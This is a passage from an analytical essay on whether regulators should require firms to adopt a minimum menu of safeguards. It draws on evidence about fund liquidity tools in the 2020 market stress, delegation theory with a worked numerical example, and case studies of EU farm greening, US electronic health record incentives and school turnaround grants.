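The main doubt is whether the apparent benefits of levies come from the managers who choose them, since careful managers may both adopt levies and attract patient investors. Dunne and colleagues partly address this. Irish managers usually introduce tools for a whole family of funds at once, so the choice doesn't depend closely on the state of any single fund. Dunne and colleagues also adjust for size, age, asset liquidity, past performance and type of investor. But fund families still differ. Those with plenty of cash were less likely to introduce new tools, and those owned largely by banks and other funds were more likely to. The study also records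 only which tools a fund had, not whether it used them in March 2020.

Their comparison bears on the argument about requiring one tool of each type. A fund with a gate and redemption in kind can satisfy the EU minimum, yet it would belong to the group that lost more money. Having a price-based tool as well helped, so the mix of tools mattered, which a simple count would have missed. The study can't show whether the gate helped, because every fund in both groups had at least one quantity-based tool. It therefore supports requiring a price-based tool but gives no evidence for or against requiring a quantity-based one.

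Jin, Kacperczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Swing Pricing and Fragility in Open-end Mutual Funds*, had better data on investors. They tracked what individual investors did in British corporate bond funds from 2006 to 2016, a period that includes the 2008 crisis. In stressed months, the average fund with ordinary pricing lost £8.86 million a month, compared with £0.2 million for a fund with swing or dual pricing.

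Because the data identify investors, Jin and colleagues could also address the selection problem more directly. They matched funds that switched to swing pricing during the period with similar funds that didn't, and tracked the same investors before and after. The same investor was significantly less likely to withdraw in a stressed period once the fund had switched. Institutions changed their behaviour most, presumably because they were the ones who had understood the advantage of leaving first. Withdrawals also hurt the later performance of funds with ordinary pricing, but this damage almost disappeared with swing pricing.

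The same study also found that funds that switched to swing pricing took in less new money in normal times. A manager who adopts it therefore loses business now for a benefit in a crisis that may be years away, which helps to explain why many went without it. Funds with swing pricing also held less cash than funds without it. That may be sensible, but it means that adding one safeguard can lead a manager to weaken another, so a regulator who counted only the new tool would overstate the gain in protection.

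Jin and colleagues and Dunne and colleagues both studied funds that had adopted the tools without an EU requirement. The British managers decided how far to swing their prices, and the adjustment nearly quadrupled in the 2008 crisis. A manager who adopts swing pricing only because the law requires a second tool could set the factor low, or set the threshold so high that the price never swings. The FSB's assessment found that swing factors varied widely in the March 2020 turmoil, even among corporate bond funds that were using the tool. The benefits in the two studies are therefore probably closer to the best a mandate could achieve than to its average effect.

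### How the prospect of a gate can start a run

Quantity-based tools are harder to assess because European funds rarely use them. Dunne and colleagues cite an ESMA survey of 541 funds in significant distress in March 2020, of which only six suspended withdrawals because of large outflows. The clearest evidence comes from the United States and is unfavorable to gates.

Investors treat shares in money market funds almost like cash. "Prime" money market funds lend mainly to companies and banks. Investors ran on these funds in 2008, and in 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a reform intended to prevent another run. From October 2016, if a prime fund's "weekly liquid assets" (those that turn into cash within a week) fell below 30% of its total assets, the fund could block withdrawals for up to ten business days in any 90-day period, charge a withdrawal fee of up to 2%, or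 do both.

Kara Stein, an SEC commissioner, warned in 2014 that investors would rush to get out before a gate closed. Two of the five commissioners voted against the reform.

In the two weeks from 9 March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds, about 30% of the funds' assets. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the gates and fees had made the withdrawals worse. Funds with lower weekly liquid assets had larger outflows, and outflows accelerated as a fund's weekly liquid assets neared the 30% line. A fund with weekly liquid assets one standard deviation lower lost about one percentage point more of its total assets per day than it would have in normal times, or a third of the average daily outflow during the crisis.

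There is an obvious innocent explanation, which is that investors flee funds that are short of cash. Li and colleagues have several reasons to doubt it:

- Investors who simply feared a shortage of cash should have cared even more about assets that turn into cash within a day. That measure had no effect on withdrawals, and the rule on gates and fees didn't refer to it.
- In the 2008 run there were no gates or fees, and withdrawals did not speed up near 30%.
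- The result survived adjustments for the riskiness of each fund's holdings, and also held when they used only the changes in liquidity that came from assets maturing on dates fixed in advance.

BlackRock, the asset manager, told its clients much the same thing at the time, calling the ratio an "amber flashing light" for investors.

Only one fund fell below 30%, and it imposed neither a gate nor a fee, so the damage came from the possibility that funds might impose them. Li and colleagues can't tell how much of the fear was about gates and how much was about fees, because the SEC had tied both to the same 30% threshold.

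The rule also distorted managers' decisions by giving them reason to keep the liquid assets meant for paying departing investors and sell less liquid ones at poor prices instead. The run eased after the Federal Reserve set up an emergency lending facility, which Li and colleagues credit with much of the recovery.

In July 2023 the SEC took away managers' option to impose gates and cut the link between fees and the 30% line (SEC, 2023). According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), it accepted that gates "may not be an effective tool" for stemming heavy withdrawals under stress. Fees had also been optional, but the SEC now required them for the funds most at risk. Institutional prime and tax-exempt funds must charge a fee whenever net withdrawals exceed 5% of assets in a day, unless the cost of selling is trivial.

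The American evidence may apply less strongly to Europe. The American threshold was the same for every fund, and investors could follow how close each fund was to it. Most European gates depend on the size of withdrawal requests, which outsiders can't easily see in advance, so investors have less warning that a gate is near. Bond funds also differ from money market funds, whose investors expect their money at once. Yet the incentive to get out early remains, and Dunne and colleagues cite research finding that gates worsened outflows from Irish money market funds near a legal threshold. In the EU, a money market fund can select a gate as its only tool.

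### What two simulations add

No real crisis has tested a whole market with compulsory tools, so researchers use models. *Assessing the macroprudential impact of liquidity management tools for investment funds* (Baena, Sydow and Wiersema, 2026), published by the European Central Bank, simulates banks, insurers and funds that trade with one another. The simulation starts with the severe scenario from the EU's 2025 bank stress test. Prices fall and outside investors withdraw money from funds. The funds, banks and insurers in the model then withdraw money from funds too, to raise cash. The tools apply only to this second round of withdrawals.

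In one version, every fund has a gate that caps withdrawals at 2% of its assets. Investors who can't get enough from a small bond fund withdraw from other funds instead, often large equity funds that can meet the demand. Total withdrawals fall by less than 0.05% of the sector's assets, but they shift away from the most vulnerable funds. In another version, every fund charges a levy of up to 2%. Both tools reduce the worst second-round losses, levies more than gates, and using both appears less effective than using levies alone. Neither tool has much effect on banks' capital.

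The model's assumptions favour the tools. Its 2% gate is very strict, since typical thresholds were between 5% and 25% in regulators' 2015 data. Its levy exactly matches the cost of selling, up to a cap, but a real manager can only estimate that cost in advance and will probably underestimate it in a crash. Most of the Irish managers in the follow-up survey had no estimate of market impact to include. Nobody in the model tries to leave before a gate closes or a levy rises, although Li and colleagues think American investors did this. Baena and colleagues acknowledge all of this except the Irish comparison, and add that funds might take more risk once they have the tools. The model may also understate the benefit of levies, because its levies don't discourage anyone from leaving and a real one might.

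Pang and Soni (2026) are more lukewarm about the tools in *Liquidity Management Tools in Investment Funds*, a report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. They model 668 European corporate bond funds with about $316 billion of assets, using the funds' December 2024 holdings. In their model, most of the losses come from the initial fall in the market, and forced sales add comparatively little. Redemption fees move the cost onto the investors who leave but barely reduce the total. Gates can reduce the losses from forced sales when the shock is large, but they keep investors from their money.

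The two simulations seem to disagree about fees and levies because they measure different things. Baena and colleagues report only second-round losses, and levies look powerful there because they bring money into the funds with the highest selling costs. Pang and Soni compare the same kind of effect with the total loss, and it looks small. If Pang and Soni are right about the proportions, the tools mostly make outcomes fairer between investors who leave and those who stay, at least in a single set of bond funds. That is still a good reason to have the tools, but it gives less reason to expect a two-tool rule to prevent a market crisis.

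### The first months of the European rule

So far the evidence on the rule itself is thin and comes mostly from the industry. In June 2026 the trade magazine Funds Europe held a panel with RiskConcile, a regulatory technology firm. The magazine's *Spotlight on liquidity management tools* (2026) reports the view that first-day compliance was mainly "a paper exercise" in big fund centres such as Luxembourg and Ireland, because they already made wide use of tools like swing pricing. RiskConcile has a commercial interest in telling managers that the hard work is still to come, but the view is consistent with the Irish survey, in which most funds had their two tools years before the deadline.

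"Paper exercise" could mean that the rule was unnecessary for these funds or that they complied in name only. The Irish figures suggest some of each, since the tools were available but many had never been used. According to the panel, the harder job is predicting how much investors will withdraw on a given day and setting thresholds to match. The panel also said that BaFin, the German regulator, expects managers to justify their thresholds with data and won't accept round percentages. If BaFin enforces this, it will be checking how well managers set thresholds, which can't be learned from counting a fund's tools. KPMG, the consultancy, expects results to depend less on the design of the tools than on who has the authority to activate them.

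The FSB and IOSCO plan to review their members' progress by the end of 2026. By 2028, Investment Executive reported, they will assess whether the reforms have adequately addressed the risks to financial stability. In July 2025, the FSB said the pace of its reforms to funds and other non-bank finance was uneven across countries.

The 2028 review will need better data than the FSB's 2022 review had. The FSB found that more funds had been adding tools to their documents since 2017, but that the mismatch between withdrawal terms and assets had not measurably shrunk. It also struggled to get data on how well the tools worked. European regulators should have more to work with by 2028, because activation reports are due from April 2027. To judge the tools' calibration as well, they will need to know what each withdrawal cost the fund and how much of that cost the departing investors paid.

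## When, in theory, does a required minimum beat free choice?

A fund manager may skip swing pricing without being careless, because the fund bears the cost while other funds get part of the benefit. The manager knows the fund far better than the regulator does, but has less reason to protect everyone affected.

Economists call this a delegation problem. A principal (here the regulator) leaves a decision to an agent (the firm) who is better informed but wants something different. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) gives regulators who leave compliance decisions to firms as one example. In the standard version, from Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*, only the agent observes the circumstances, and the principal can't pay for good decisions. The principal can only fix in advance which decisions are allowed, and the agent then picks the one it prefers. Under fairly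 general conditions, the principal should give the agent more freedom the closer their interests are, which is known as the "ally principle".

### Four safeguards and a firm that bears a fifth of the harm

Suppose a firm's activity causes harm worth 20 if nobody does anything about it. Four safeguards are available.

| Safeguard | Share of the harm it stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5 |
| B | 50% | 4 |
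| C | 20% | 1 |
| D | 15% | 1 |

The safeguards act independently, so each stops a fixed percentage of the harm that the others don't stop. Using A and C leaves 20 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 6.4 of harm and costs 6, for a total social cost of 12.4. This is the lowest total among the 16 possible combinations, including using no safeguards.

Now suppose the firm bears only 20% of the harm. Perhaps the rest falls on strangers who can't trace it to the firm, or the firm has assets of only 4 and would go bankrupt before paying more. With no safeguards, the firm's share of the harm is 4. Safeguard C would reduce that by 0.8 but costs 1, and the other safeguards are even worse value for the firm. If the firm is free to choose, it adopts none of them, and society bears a cost of 20.

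If a menu rule requires any two of the four safeguards, the firm picks C and D, the cheapest pair for itself, and the social cost falls to 15.6. If the rule instead requires one of A or B and one of C or D, the firm picks B and C, and the social cost falls to 13.

The ranking depends heavily on how much of the harm the firm bears. The figures in brackets are social costs.

| Share borne by the firm | Free choice | Any two | One of A or B, and one of C or D |
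|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nothing (20) | C and D (15.6) | B and C (13) |
| 30% | C (17) | C and D (15.6) | B and C (13) |
| 45% | C and D (15.6) | C and D (15.6) | B and C (13) |
| 100% | A and C (12.4) | A and C (12.4) | A and C (12.4) |

Once the firm bears about 42% of the harm, it chooses C and D without a requirement, so the two-item minimum has no effect. At 62.5% or more, it chooses A and C under all three regimes. A liability law that made the firm pay for most of the harm would therefore produce the ideal result without the regulator needing to know anything about the safeguards, which is the best theoretical case for free choice.

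Liability gives firms too little reason to take precautions when the harm is hard to trace or too large for them to pay, and insurance can weaken that incentive further. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, note that insured homeowners have too little reason to invest in fire prevention because the insurer pays for the damage. One remedy is to subsidise fire extinguishers. Requiring them would address the same problem.

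### Why forbid a combination that does some good?

The category requirement works by ruling out the pair C and D, although that pair is much better for society than nothing. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, explain why this can be sensible. In their model, the principal can check the project that the agent proposes but doesn't know what else the agent could have proposed. If the agent sometimes has more than one option, the principal should forbid some projects that are worth doing, in the hope that the agent will propose a better one.

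An earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), illustrates this with company mergers. A firm can choose between two mergers that would both benefit society, and it prefers the more profitable one even if the other would do more good overall. If the authority approves any merger with a positive total benefit, the firm will propose the more profitable one. If the authority approves only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the firm may propose the better one instead. But if the firm has only one possible merger, the stricter test can block a merger that would have benefited society.

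The argument is strongest against the options that the agent likes best. A project that barely benefits the agent needs no extra requirement, because forbidding it is unlikely to push the agent towards anything better. The more the agent gains from a project, the higher the standard it should have to meet. The cheapest pair in the four-safeguard example therefore deserves the most suspicion.

Small changes to the permission set can substantially change the social cost. Free choice allows all 16 combinations of the four safeguards, "any two" allows the 11 that contain at least two, and the category requirement allows nine. Moving from "any two" to the category requirement removes only two combinations, A with B and C with D, but reduces the social cost from 15.6 to 13.

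Raising the minimum to three would do slightly better. The list has only two cheap items, so the third would have to be a strong one, and the firm would choose B, C and D, for a social cost of 12.8. But that advantage depends on the list having no other cheap item. If someone adds a safeguard E that stops 10% of the harm at a cost of 1, the firm picks C, D and E, and the social cost rises to 15.24. Adding E would not change the result under the category requirement, as long as E went in the group with C and D.

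Two results favor giving the agent more freedom. Armstrong and Vickers show that when the agent must work to find projects, the principal may benefit from allowing some slightly harmful ones, since an agent who expects a refusal won't search. A regulator who wants firms to invent new safeguards has a similar reason to be generous with an equivalence clause. Armstrong and Vickers also cite an effect that their own model leaves out: in an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld, people lost motivation when someone restricted their choices.

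### Firms that need different things

If every firm were like the one in the example and the regulator knew the figures, there would be no reason to offer a menu, because the regulator could order everyone to adopt A and C.

Suppose instead that A does nothing at some firms, while B, C and D work as before. If ordered to adopt A and C, such a firm has harm of 16 and spends 6, for a total of 22, which is worse than having no safeguards. Under the category requirement it uses B and C, as the other firms do, for a total of 13. If more than one firm in 16 is like this, the category requirement has a lower average total than the order. So prescribing even the best set for a typical firm is risky when the regulator can't tell which firms are atypical.

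Variety can also count against a menu rule. If only A works for a firm, and the firm bears all the harm, it adopts A alone and the total is 13. A two-item minimum makes it waste another 1 on C or D, raising the total to 14. Such waste is the usual complaint about required minimums, though here it is modest.

The result is much worse if that firm bears only 20% of the harm. Its cheapest way to comply is to adopt C and D, which do nothing for it, so society bears the full 20 in harm plus 2 for the safeguards. This is worse than free choice. The category requirement produces a total of 14, because the firm must adopt A or B, and A is the better value even at the firm's small share of the harm.

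Neither version is best for all firms. If only C and D work at a firm, the category requirement makes it add B, which is useless there, and its total cost is 21, compared with 15.6 under "any two". If all the other firms are like the original one, the category requirement has the lower average cost as long as fewer than about a third of firms have no use for A or B.

Firms also differ in how much harm they could do. Together, C and D stop 32% of that harm and cost 2, so they are worth having only where the unchecked harm exceeds 6.25. For B and C, the threshold is about 8.3. A firm that could cause harm of only 3 should adopt neither pair, and a sensible rule would exempt it or require less.

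### How much does the regulator have to know?

To write a menu rule, the regulator has to know that the listed items are generally worth having. To write a category requirement, it also has to know something about which items do the most good. But it doesn't need to get every item right, because the firm also stands to lose from the harm and so will correct some of the regulator's mistakes.

Suppose the regulator believes that B stops 50% of the harm, but at one firm it stops only 10%. An order to adopt B and C would give a social cost of 19.4, barely below the cost of doing nothing. Under the category requirement, if the firm knows this, it switches to A and C, even if it bears only 20% of the harm. It would not buy protection voluntarily because it ignores the harm to others, but once it has to buy some, it prefers the more effective option. Its own cost is 7.28 with A and C, compared with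 7.88 with B and C, and the social cost falls to the ideal 12.4.

A spending requirement makes even more use of this. If the firm must spend at least 6 on safeguards but can choose which ones, it picks A and C, since it can no longer save money by choosing something weaker. Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, studies a principal who delegates many decisions without knowing what the agent wants. He finds that budgets, quotas and rankings can be the best protection against the worst case, because every type of agent then behaves as if it shared the principal's aims. In practice, a firm could overpay a friendly supplier for a weak safeguard, and the regulator would have to know that 6 was about the right amount. A rule that counts items is easier to check, but it lets the firm save money on quality.

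Some theory also addresses whether to set one overall requirement or a separate one for each category. *Delegating Resource Allocation* (Galperti, 2015) analyses floors and caps on how much an agent spends in each category. It finds that the best policy may restrict categories where the principal and agent agree, to limit the damage from those where they don't. By contrast, *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that a single limit across many independent decisions can come close to the ideal, because it lets the agent trade one decision against another and so use more of its information.

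The best rule depends on what the principal knows. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) assumes a principal with no reliable idea of which circumstances are likely. Separate limits for each decision then protect best against the worst case, at least if the conflict of interest is much the same in each. A regulator facing an unfamiliar industry is closer to this position than to Frankel's, so the result gives some support to category requirements over a single count or total.

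A related paper, *Delegation without Priors* (2026), finds that the principal should always allow a default and a limited range around it, and grant wider discretion only when there is a strong enough case for departing from the default. It gives the example of a dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer but wants a justification for a much higher one. An equivalence clause works similarly.

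These results only roughly fit a list of safeguards. Kleiner points out in *Optimal delegation* that most of the literature deals with one decision on a single scale, such as how much to spend. For such decisions, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that an unbroken range of permitted choices is best when the two sides' interests are close enough. A floor on spending creates such a range. A menu rule is cruder, because two items from a list may provide a lot of protection or very little.

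How much this crudeness matters depends on how much the listed safeguards differ in quality. If each of the four stopped 40% of the harm and cost 3, requiring any two would leave a total of 13.2, the lowest possible with that list. A firm bearing 20% of the harm would still adopt none of them on its own. So a plain count can be ideal when the safeguards are about equally good, and the regulator needs categories only when they aren't.

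### What happens to the work nobody counts?

So far we have assumed that the firm adopts each safeguard properly. But it is usually easier for a regulator to see whether a safeguard exists than whether anyone maintains it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom study an agent with several tasks, some easy to measure and some hard. Rewarding the measurable task makes the agent work harder at it and give less attention to the rest. Their main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no reward for measured results.

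In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) applies the idea to safety. He suggests that pressure for measurable exploration results probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. People under pressure put off repairing a faulty part because a slight delay may seem to carry little risk, especially in a backup system.

In the four-safeguard example, suppose that half of B's cost of 4 is upkeep, that B stops only 10% of the harm without upkeep instead of 50%, and that the regulator checks only that B is installed. A firm bearing 20% of the harm then meets the category requirement by installing B, neglecting it and adding C. This costs the firm 5.88 in total, compared with 6.60 if it maintained B. The social cost is 17.4, compared with 15.6 under the bare two-item minimum, where the firm chooses C and D. The category requirement does worse here because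 it leads the firm to choose B, which is more effective when maintained but easier to neglect while still complying.

Modest enforcement would reverse this. The firm gains only 0.72 by skipping the upkeep, so a one-in-ten chance of a penalty above 7.2 would make neglect unprofitable. But the inspector has to be able to recognise neglect, and a heavier fine for having too few items doesn't help with that. We would need evidence to know how often firms pick the easiest items or let the required ones decay.

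Multitask theory doesn't generally favour free choice, though. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that restrictions can replace incentives when performance is hard to assess. An employer who can't measure an office worker's output may forbid outside work during office hours. A regulator who can't measure how much harm a firm prevents has a similar reason to require particular safeguards instead of rewarding safety itself. Requiring safeguards becomes difficult when the regulator can't observe them properly either.

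### When safeguards fail together

The example also assumes that the safeguards act independently. If they overlap, adding a second one prevents less harm. C costs 1, so adding it to A lowers the social cost only if it stops more than 12.5% of the harm that A lets through. If C stopped only harm that A already stops, adding it would raise the social cost from 13 to 14.

Engineers have a simple way of estimating how much shared weaknesses matter, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Let *q* be the probability that a safeguard fails when needed, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause it shares with the other safeguard. Two equally reliable safeguards then both fail with a probability of about

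P = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If each of two safeguards fails 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, the probability that both fail is P = 0.01 + 0.09² = 1.81%. The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. If the failures were fully independent, P would be 1%.

The model assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard in the group, so adding a third safeguard only changes the ((1 − β)q)² term to ((1 − β)q)³.

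| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 1.08% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% |
| 30% | 3.49% | 3.03% |

With β at 10%, adding safeguards can't bring the chance that they all fail below 1%, because the shared cause alone disables all of them 1% of the time. Making two safeguards different enough to reduce β from 10% to 1% lowers that chance by almost exactly as much as adding a third. This supports category requirements even if all the safeguards are equally strong.

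The problem also gets relatively worse as safeguards become more reliable. If each fails only 1% of the time and β stays at 10%, both fail together about 0.11% of the time, nearly 11 times the rate for independent safeguards.

A checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives β values of 1% to 10% for sensors and for the devices that act on their signals, according to *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen. An older checklist gives 30% for the worst designs. These figures are for hardware, and many come from expert judgement. β could well be higher for safeguards that share a team, software and procedures, since failures are known to spread through all three.

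Choosing different types of safeguard doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in a handbook for its risk analysts. Some of the plant's backup water pumps were driven by electric motors and some by a steam turbine, but the packing in both kinds failed. Under a category requirement based on how the pumps were driven, they would have counted as diverse.

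Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because a mixture of equipment is more complex and makes maintenance mistakes more likely. The Irish fund companies that standardised on one tool may have had similar reasons.

### Which conditions favour which regime?

| Condition | Free choice | A plain minimum number | A minimum with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm the firm bears | Most of it | Little | Little |
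| Variety among firms | Some firms need few or no safeguards | Nearly all need protection, but different items suit them | Nearly all have a use for something in each group |
| The regulator's knowledge | Too poor to write a sound list | Good enough to say that each item is worth having | Good enough to sort items by strength or by how they fail |
| Spread of quality on the list | Wide, and the regulator can't rank the items | Narrow | Wide, with a ranking the regulator trusts |
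| Ease of checking | Harm is easy to trace to the firm | Inspectors can see that an item is present and working | The same, above all for the expensive items |

The share of the harm that a firm itself bears matters most. A firm that bears nearly all of it will usually choose well no matter how little the regulator knows, and a required minimum can then only waste the firm's money. A firm that bears almost none will look for the cheapest way to comply with any rule, so the outcome depends on the quality of the list and the inspections.

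Neither approach works well in an industry where firms vary widely, bear little of the harm, and produce results that are hard to observe. Free choice fails because firms have little incentive to choose good safeguards, and a fixed list fits many of them badly. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that when firms vary and results are hard to monitor, regulators can do better by requiring planning and internal controls instead of particular measures. A suitability duty takes the same approach. It would stop the firm for which only A works from complying by adopting C and D, provided someone could tell that C and D were useless there. But Coglianese and Lazer concede that it is often unclear what counts as good management, so the regulator has to get much more involved in how the firm runs itself.

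## Do organisations pick the easiest items on the list?

In theory, a firm that bears little of the harm it causes will meet a required minimum with the cheapest items available. Three large public programmes have good enough records to check this: EU farm subsidies, American payments for using electronic health records, and American attempts to rescue failing schools. In all three, participants chose the less demanding items most often. It is harder to establish whether those items were also sensible choices, though data from the health records programme allow a rough test.

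### Farmers and the 5% for wildlife

In 2015 the EU tied 30% of its direct payments to farmers, about €12 billion a year, to a scheme called greening. Two of its three parts were fixed rules on growing more than one crop and keeping permanent grassland. The third allowed a choice. Farmers with more than 15 hectares of arable land had to devote the equivalent of 5% of it to "ecological focus areas", mainly to protect biodiversity, and EU law listed 19 types of area that counted.

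Some types, such as fallow land and hedges, produce nothing to sell, but five let the farmer keep producing. These include nitrogen-fixing crops, such as soy, and catch crops, which cover the soil between main crops.

In its 2011 impact assessment, the European Commission advised against a menu of measures. It warned that farmers would "choose the measures with which they comply already" or the cheapest ones, and favoured a short set of measures with large benefits. The European Court of Auditors' *Greening* (2017), an audit of the scheme's first two years, found that these risks had largely come true.

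The productive types made up 54% of the focus areas that farmers declared in 2015, and 58% in 2016. The auditors cite two studies which found that the two main types, nitrogen-fixing crops and catch crops, brought no significant benefit for biodiversity. Both can improve soil and water, but the EU had introduced focus areas mainly for wildlife.

German farmers favoured crops even more heavily. *The EU's ecological focus areas* (Zinngrebe, Pe'er and colleagues, 2017) reports that catch crops made up 68% of the German area in 2015, fallow land 16.2%, nitrogen-fixing crops 11.8% and everything else 4%. Experts consulted for the paper attributed farmers' choices mostly to paperwork and money, and hardly at all to ecology. Their view is second-hand evidence about farmers' motives, but it fits the figures.

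Each national government could shorten the list before farmers chose from it, and all 28 kept at least some of the productive types. The auditors examined five countries closely and found that governments mainly wanted to spare farmers and themselves trouble. Spain planned to include landscape features for their environmental value but dropped them because its land register would have had to record each one. The Netherlands and Poland commissioned expert advice on which types to offer, then rejected key parts of it in favour of options that were less demanding for farmers.

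The Commission often asked governments to explain how a particular nitrogen-fixing crop helped wildlife, but it had no power to remove the crop from the list. Of the five countries, only France had justified each species it allowed.

Much of what farmers declared was there already. In Poland, features and practices in place in 2014 would have exceeded the requirement by 30%. Across the EU, farmers subject to the 5% rule declared twice the area they needed. The auditors compared a sample of farms before and after the scheme began, and estimated that it had created new focus areas on only about 1% of EU farmland. The Commission's researchers used an economic model and estimated 2.4%, and about 5% for all three parts of greening together. The Commission's headline indicator showed 73% of farmland as subject to greening, because it included all the land of any farm with at least one obligation.

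The area of land that changed under the menu can understate its benefits, because a strip of wild flowers can feed pollinators for several fields around it. In the Commission's model, the two fixed rules changed practice on less farmland than the menu did, with 1.8% for the rule on growing several crops and 1.5% for the grassland rule. The auditors blame most of the waste on requirements that matched normal farming, and a fixed rule can be as undemanding as a menu. The problem specific to the menu was that it let farmers who did have to change something choose a crop that did little for wildlife.

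The Commission later banned pesticides on the productive types but kept them on the list, which made them more useful to wildlife. The EU ended greening in 2023. It then required larger arable farms to keep a minimum share of their land as fallow or landscape features to receive subsidies, but dropped that minimum in 2024 after farmers' protests.

### Doctors, hospitals and electronic records

In 2009 the US Congress voted to pay doctors and hospitals for making "meaningful use" of electronic health records. In the programme's first stage, from 2011, professionals had to meet 15 core objectives and hospitals 14, and both had to choose five more from a menu of ten, according to *"Meaningful use" of electronic health records and its relevance to laboratories*. At least one of the five chosen objectives had to involve sending data to a public health agency.

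The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that ran the programme, published the choices of about 305,000 professionals and 4,400 hospitals in *Medicare & Medicaid EHR Incentive Programs* (2015). For each item, the table shows how many did not choose it as one of their five.

| Menu item | Professionals who skipped it | Hospitals that skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking prescriptions against a list of approved drugs | 15% | 19% |
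| Sending immunisation data to a registry | 17% | 36% |
| Making lists of patients with a given condition | 29% | 45% |
| Storing lab results in the record | 34% | 14% |
| Giving patients educational material | 40% | 56% |
| Reconciling a patient's medicines after a move between providers | 48% | 69% |
| Sending data on symptoms, to help detect outbreaks | 70% | 76% |
| Giving patients timely online access to their records | 71% | Not on the list |
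| Sending patients reminders | 79% | Not on the list |
| Sending a summary of care when a patient moves on | 82% | 91% |
| Recording patients' advance directives | Not on the list | 8% |
| Sending lab results to public health agencies | Not on the list | 82% |

Most of the popular items are done within the practice's or hospital's own software. The drug check and the patient lists were especially easy, since participants only had to report whether they had done them and didn't have to reach a set percentage of patients. Most of the unpopular items depend on someone else, such as another provider who takes over the patient or an agency that receives the data.

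Many professionals who chose the immunisation data item never sent any data, so it is less of an exception than it looks. A participant could select an item and then claim an exclusion from it, for example because the local health agency couldn't accept electronic data. The excluded item still counted towards the minimum but required nothing, which made it the easiest kind to choose. Only 41% of professionals tested sending immunisation data, while 42% claimed the exclusion. *The Medicare Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* (2013), an analysis of 237,267 professionals, found that 90.2% claimed at least one exclusion from the core or the menu and half claimed two or more, and called some of the patterns "troubling". Many exclusions were surely legitimate, since a doctor who writes hardly any prescriptions, for example, has no use for electronic prescribing.

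Most hospitals chose only the minimum number of public health items. They had to pick at least one of three, and *Percent of Hospitals Selecting, without Exclusion, at Least One Public Health Measure* (Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT, 2014) shows that between 85% and 95% picked exactly one in each group and year it covers. Among hospitals that joined in 2011, the share choosing more than one rose only from about 9% in their first year to 13% in their third.

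Participants who chose an item usually did far more than it required. Professionals who chose reminders sent them to 63% of the relevant patients on average, when 20% would have been enough. Those who chose educational material gave it to 58% of patients, when the threshold was 10%. These figures suggest that the thresholds were low and that many participants chose things they were already doing well.

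The programme coincided with a rapid spread of electronic records. The share of office-based doctors who used them rose from 42% in 2008 to 89% in 2015, according to *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records and Ambulatory Healthcare Quality Measures*. The government paid out more than $30 billion between 2011 and 2018. The payments and the compulsory core probably account for most of any increase the programme caused, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of the menu.

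The menu shrank in two steps. Stage 2, which CMS set out in 2012, made at least seven of the ten hospital items compulsory and added new ones to the menu. The pattern of choice stayed the same, with only 2% of professionals in Stage 2 skipping electronic notes and 89% skipping the reporting of cancer cases. In October 2015 CMS abolished the division between core and menu items (Federal Register, 2015). It wanted to simplify the programme and remove items that were redundant, duplicated others, or were so widely adopted that they no longer distinguished good performance from bad. CMS did not cite the avoidance of hard items as a reason, and it even kept a small menu for public health reporting, where hospitals had done the bare minimum.

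### Failing schools

The No Child Left Behind Act, which governed federal school funding from 2002, required schools that kept missing their test targets to restructure. A school could reopen as a charter school, replace most of the staff responsible for its failure, bring in an outside manager, submit to a state takeover, or make any other major change to how it was run. The Center on Education Policy, a research group that followed restructuring in several states, found that the last option was by far the most common choice. It resembled an equivalence clause, except that schools did not have to show that their change would do as much as a new staff or a new manager.

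From 2010 the federal Department of Education took a stricter line with the worst schools. A district that wanted a School Improvement Grant, worth up to $2 million a year for each school, had to choose one of four models:

- **Closure** sent the pupils to better schools.
- **Restart** handed the school to a charter operator or outside manager.
- **Turnaround** replaced the principal and at least half the staff.
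- **Transformation** replaced the principal but let the teachers stay, alongside new teacher evaluations and more teaching time.

About three-quarters of the first schools to receive grants used transformation, the only model that let a school stay open under the same management with most of its teachers. About a fifth used turnaround, and only a few per cent restarted or closed. The department had expected this, so it barred any district with nine or more eligible schools from using transformation in more than half of them.

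The Institute of Education Sciences, the department's research arm, published an evaluation in 2017 that compared schools just above and just below the cut-offs for grant eligibility, since these schools should otherwise be much alike. The grants had no significant effect on maths or reading scores, high school graduation or college enrolment. The evaluators also found no evidence that the grants led schools to adopt more of the practices the programme promoted, so the grants may have changed schools less than the names of the models suggest.

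The evaluation can't show whether the programme failed because districts chose the easier model, since it tested the grants as a whole and most of the schools it studied had made the same choice. The evaluators did compare models, and found larger maths gains with turnaround than with transformation in the higher grades, but no difference in elementary school. Turnaround, the harder model, might have worked somewhat better for older pupils, but the schools that chose it may have differed from the others to begin with.

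Congress ended the grants with the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015. Districts now design their own plans for failing schools and must base them on evidence, which is much closer to free choice under a general duty.

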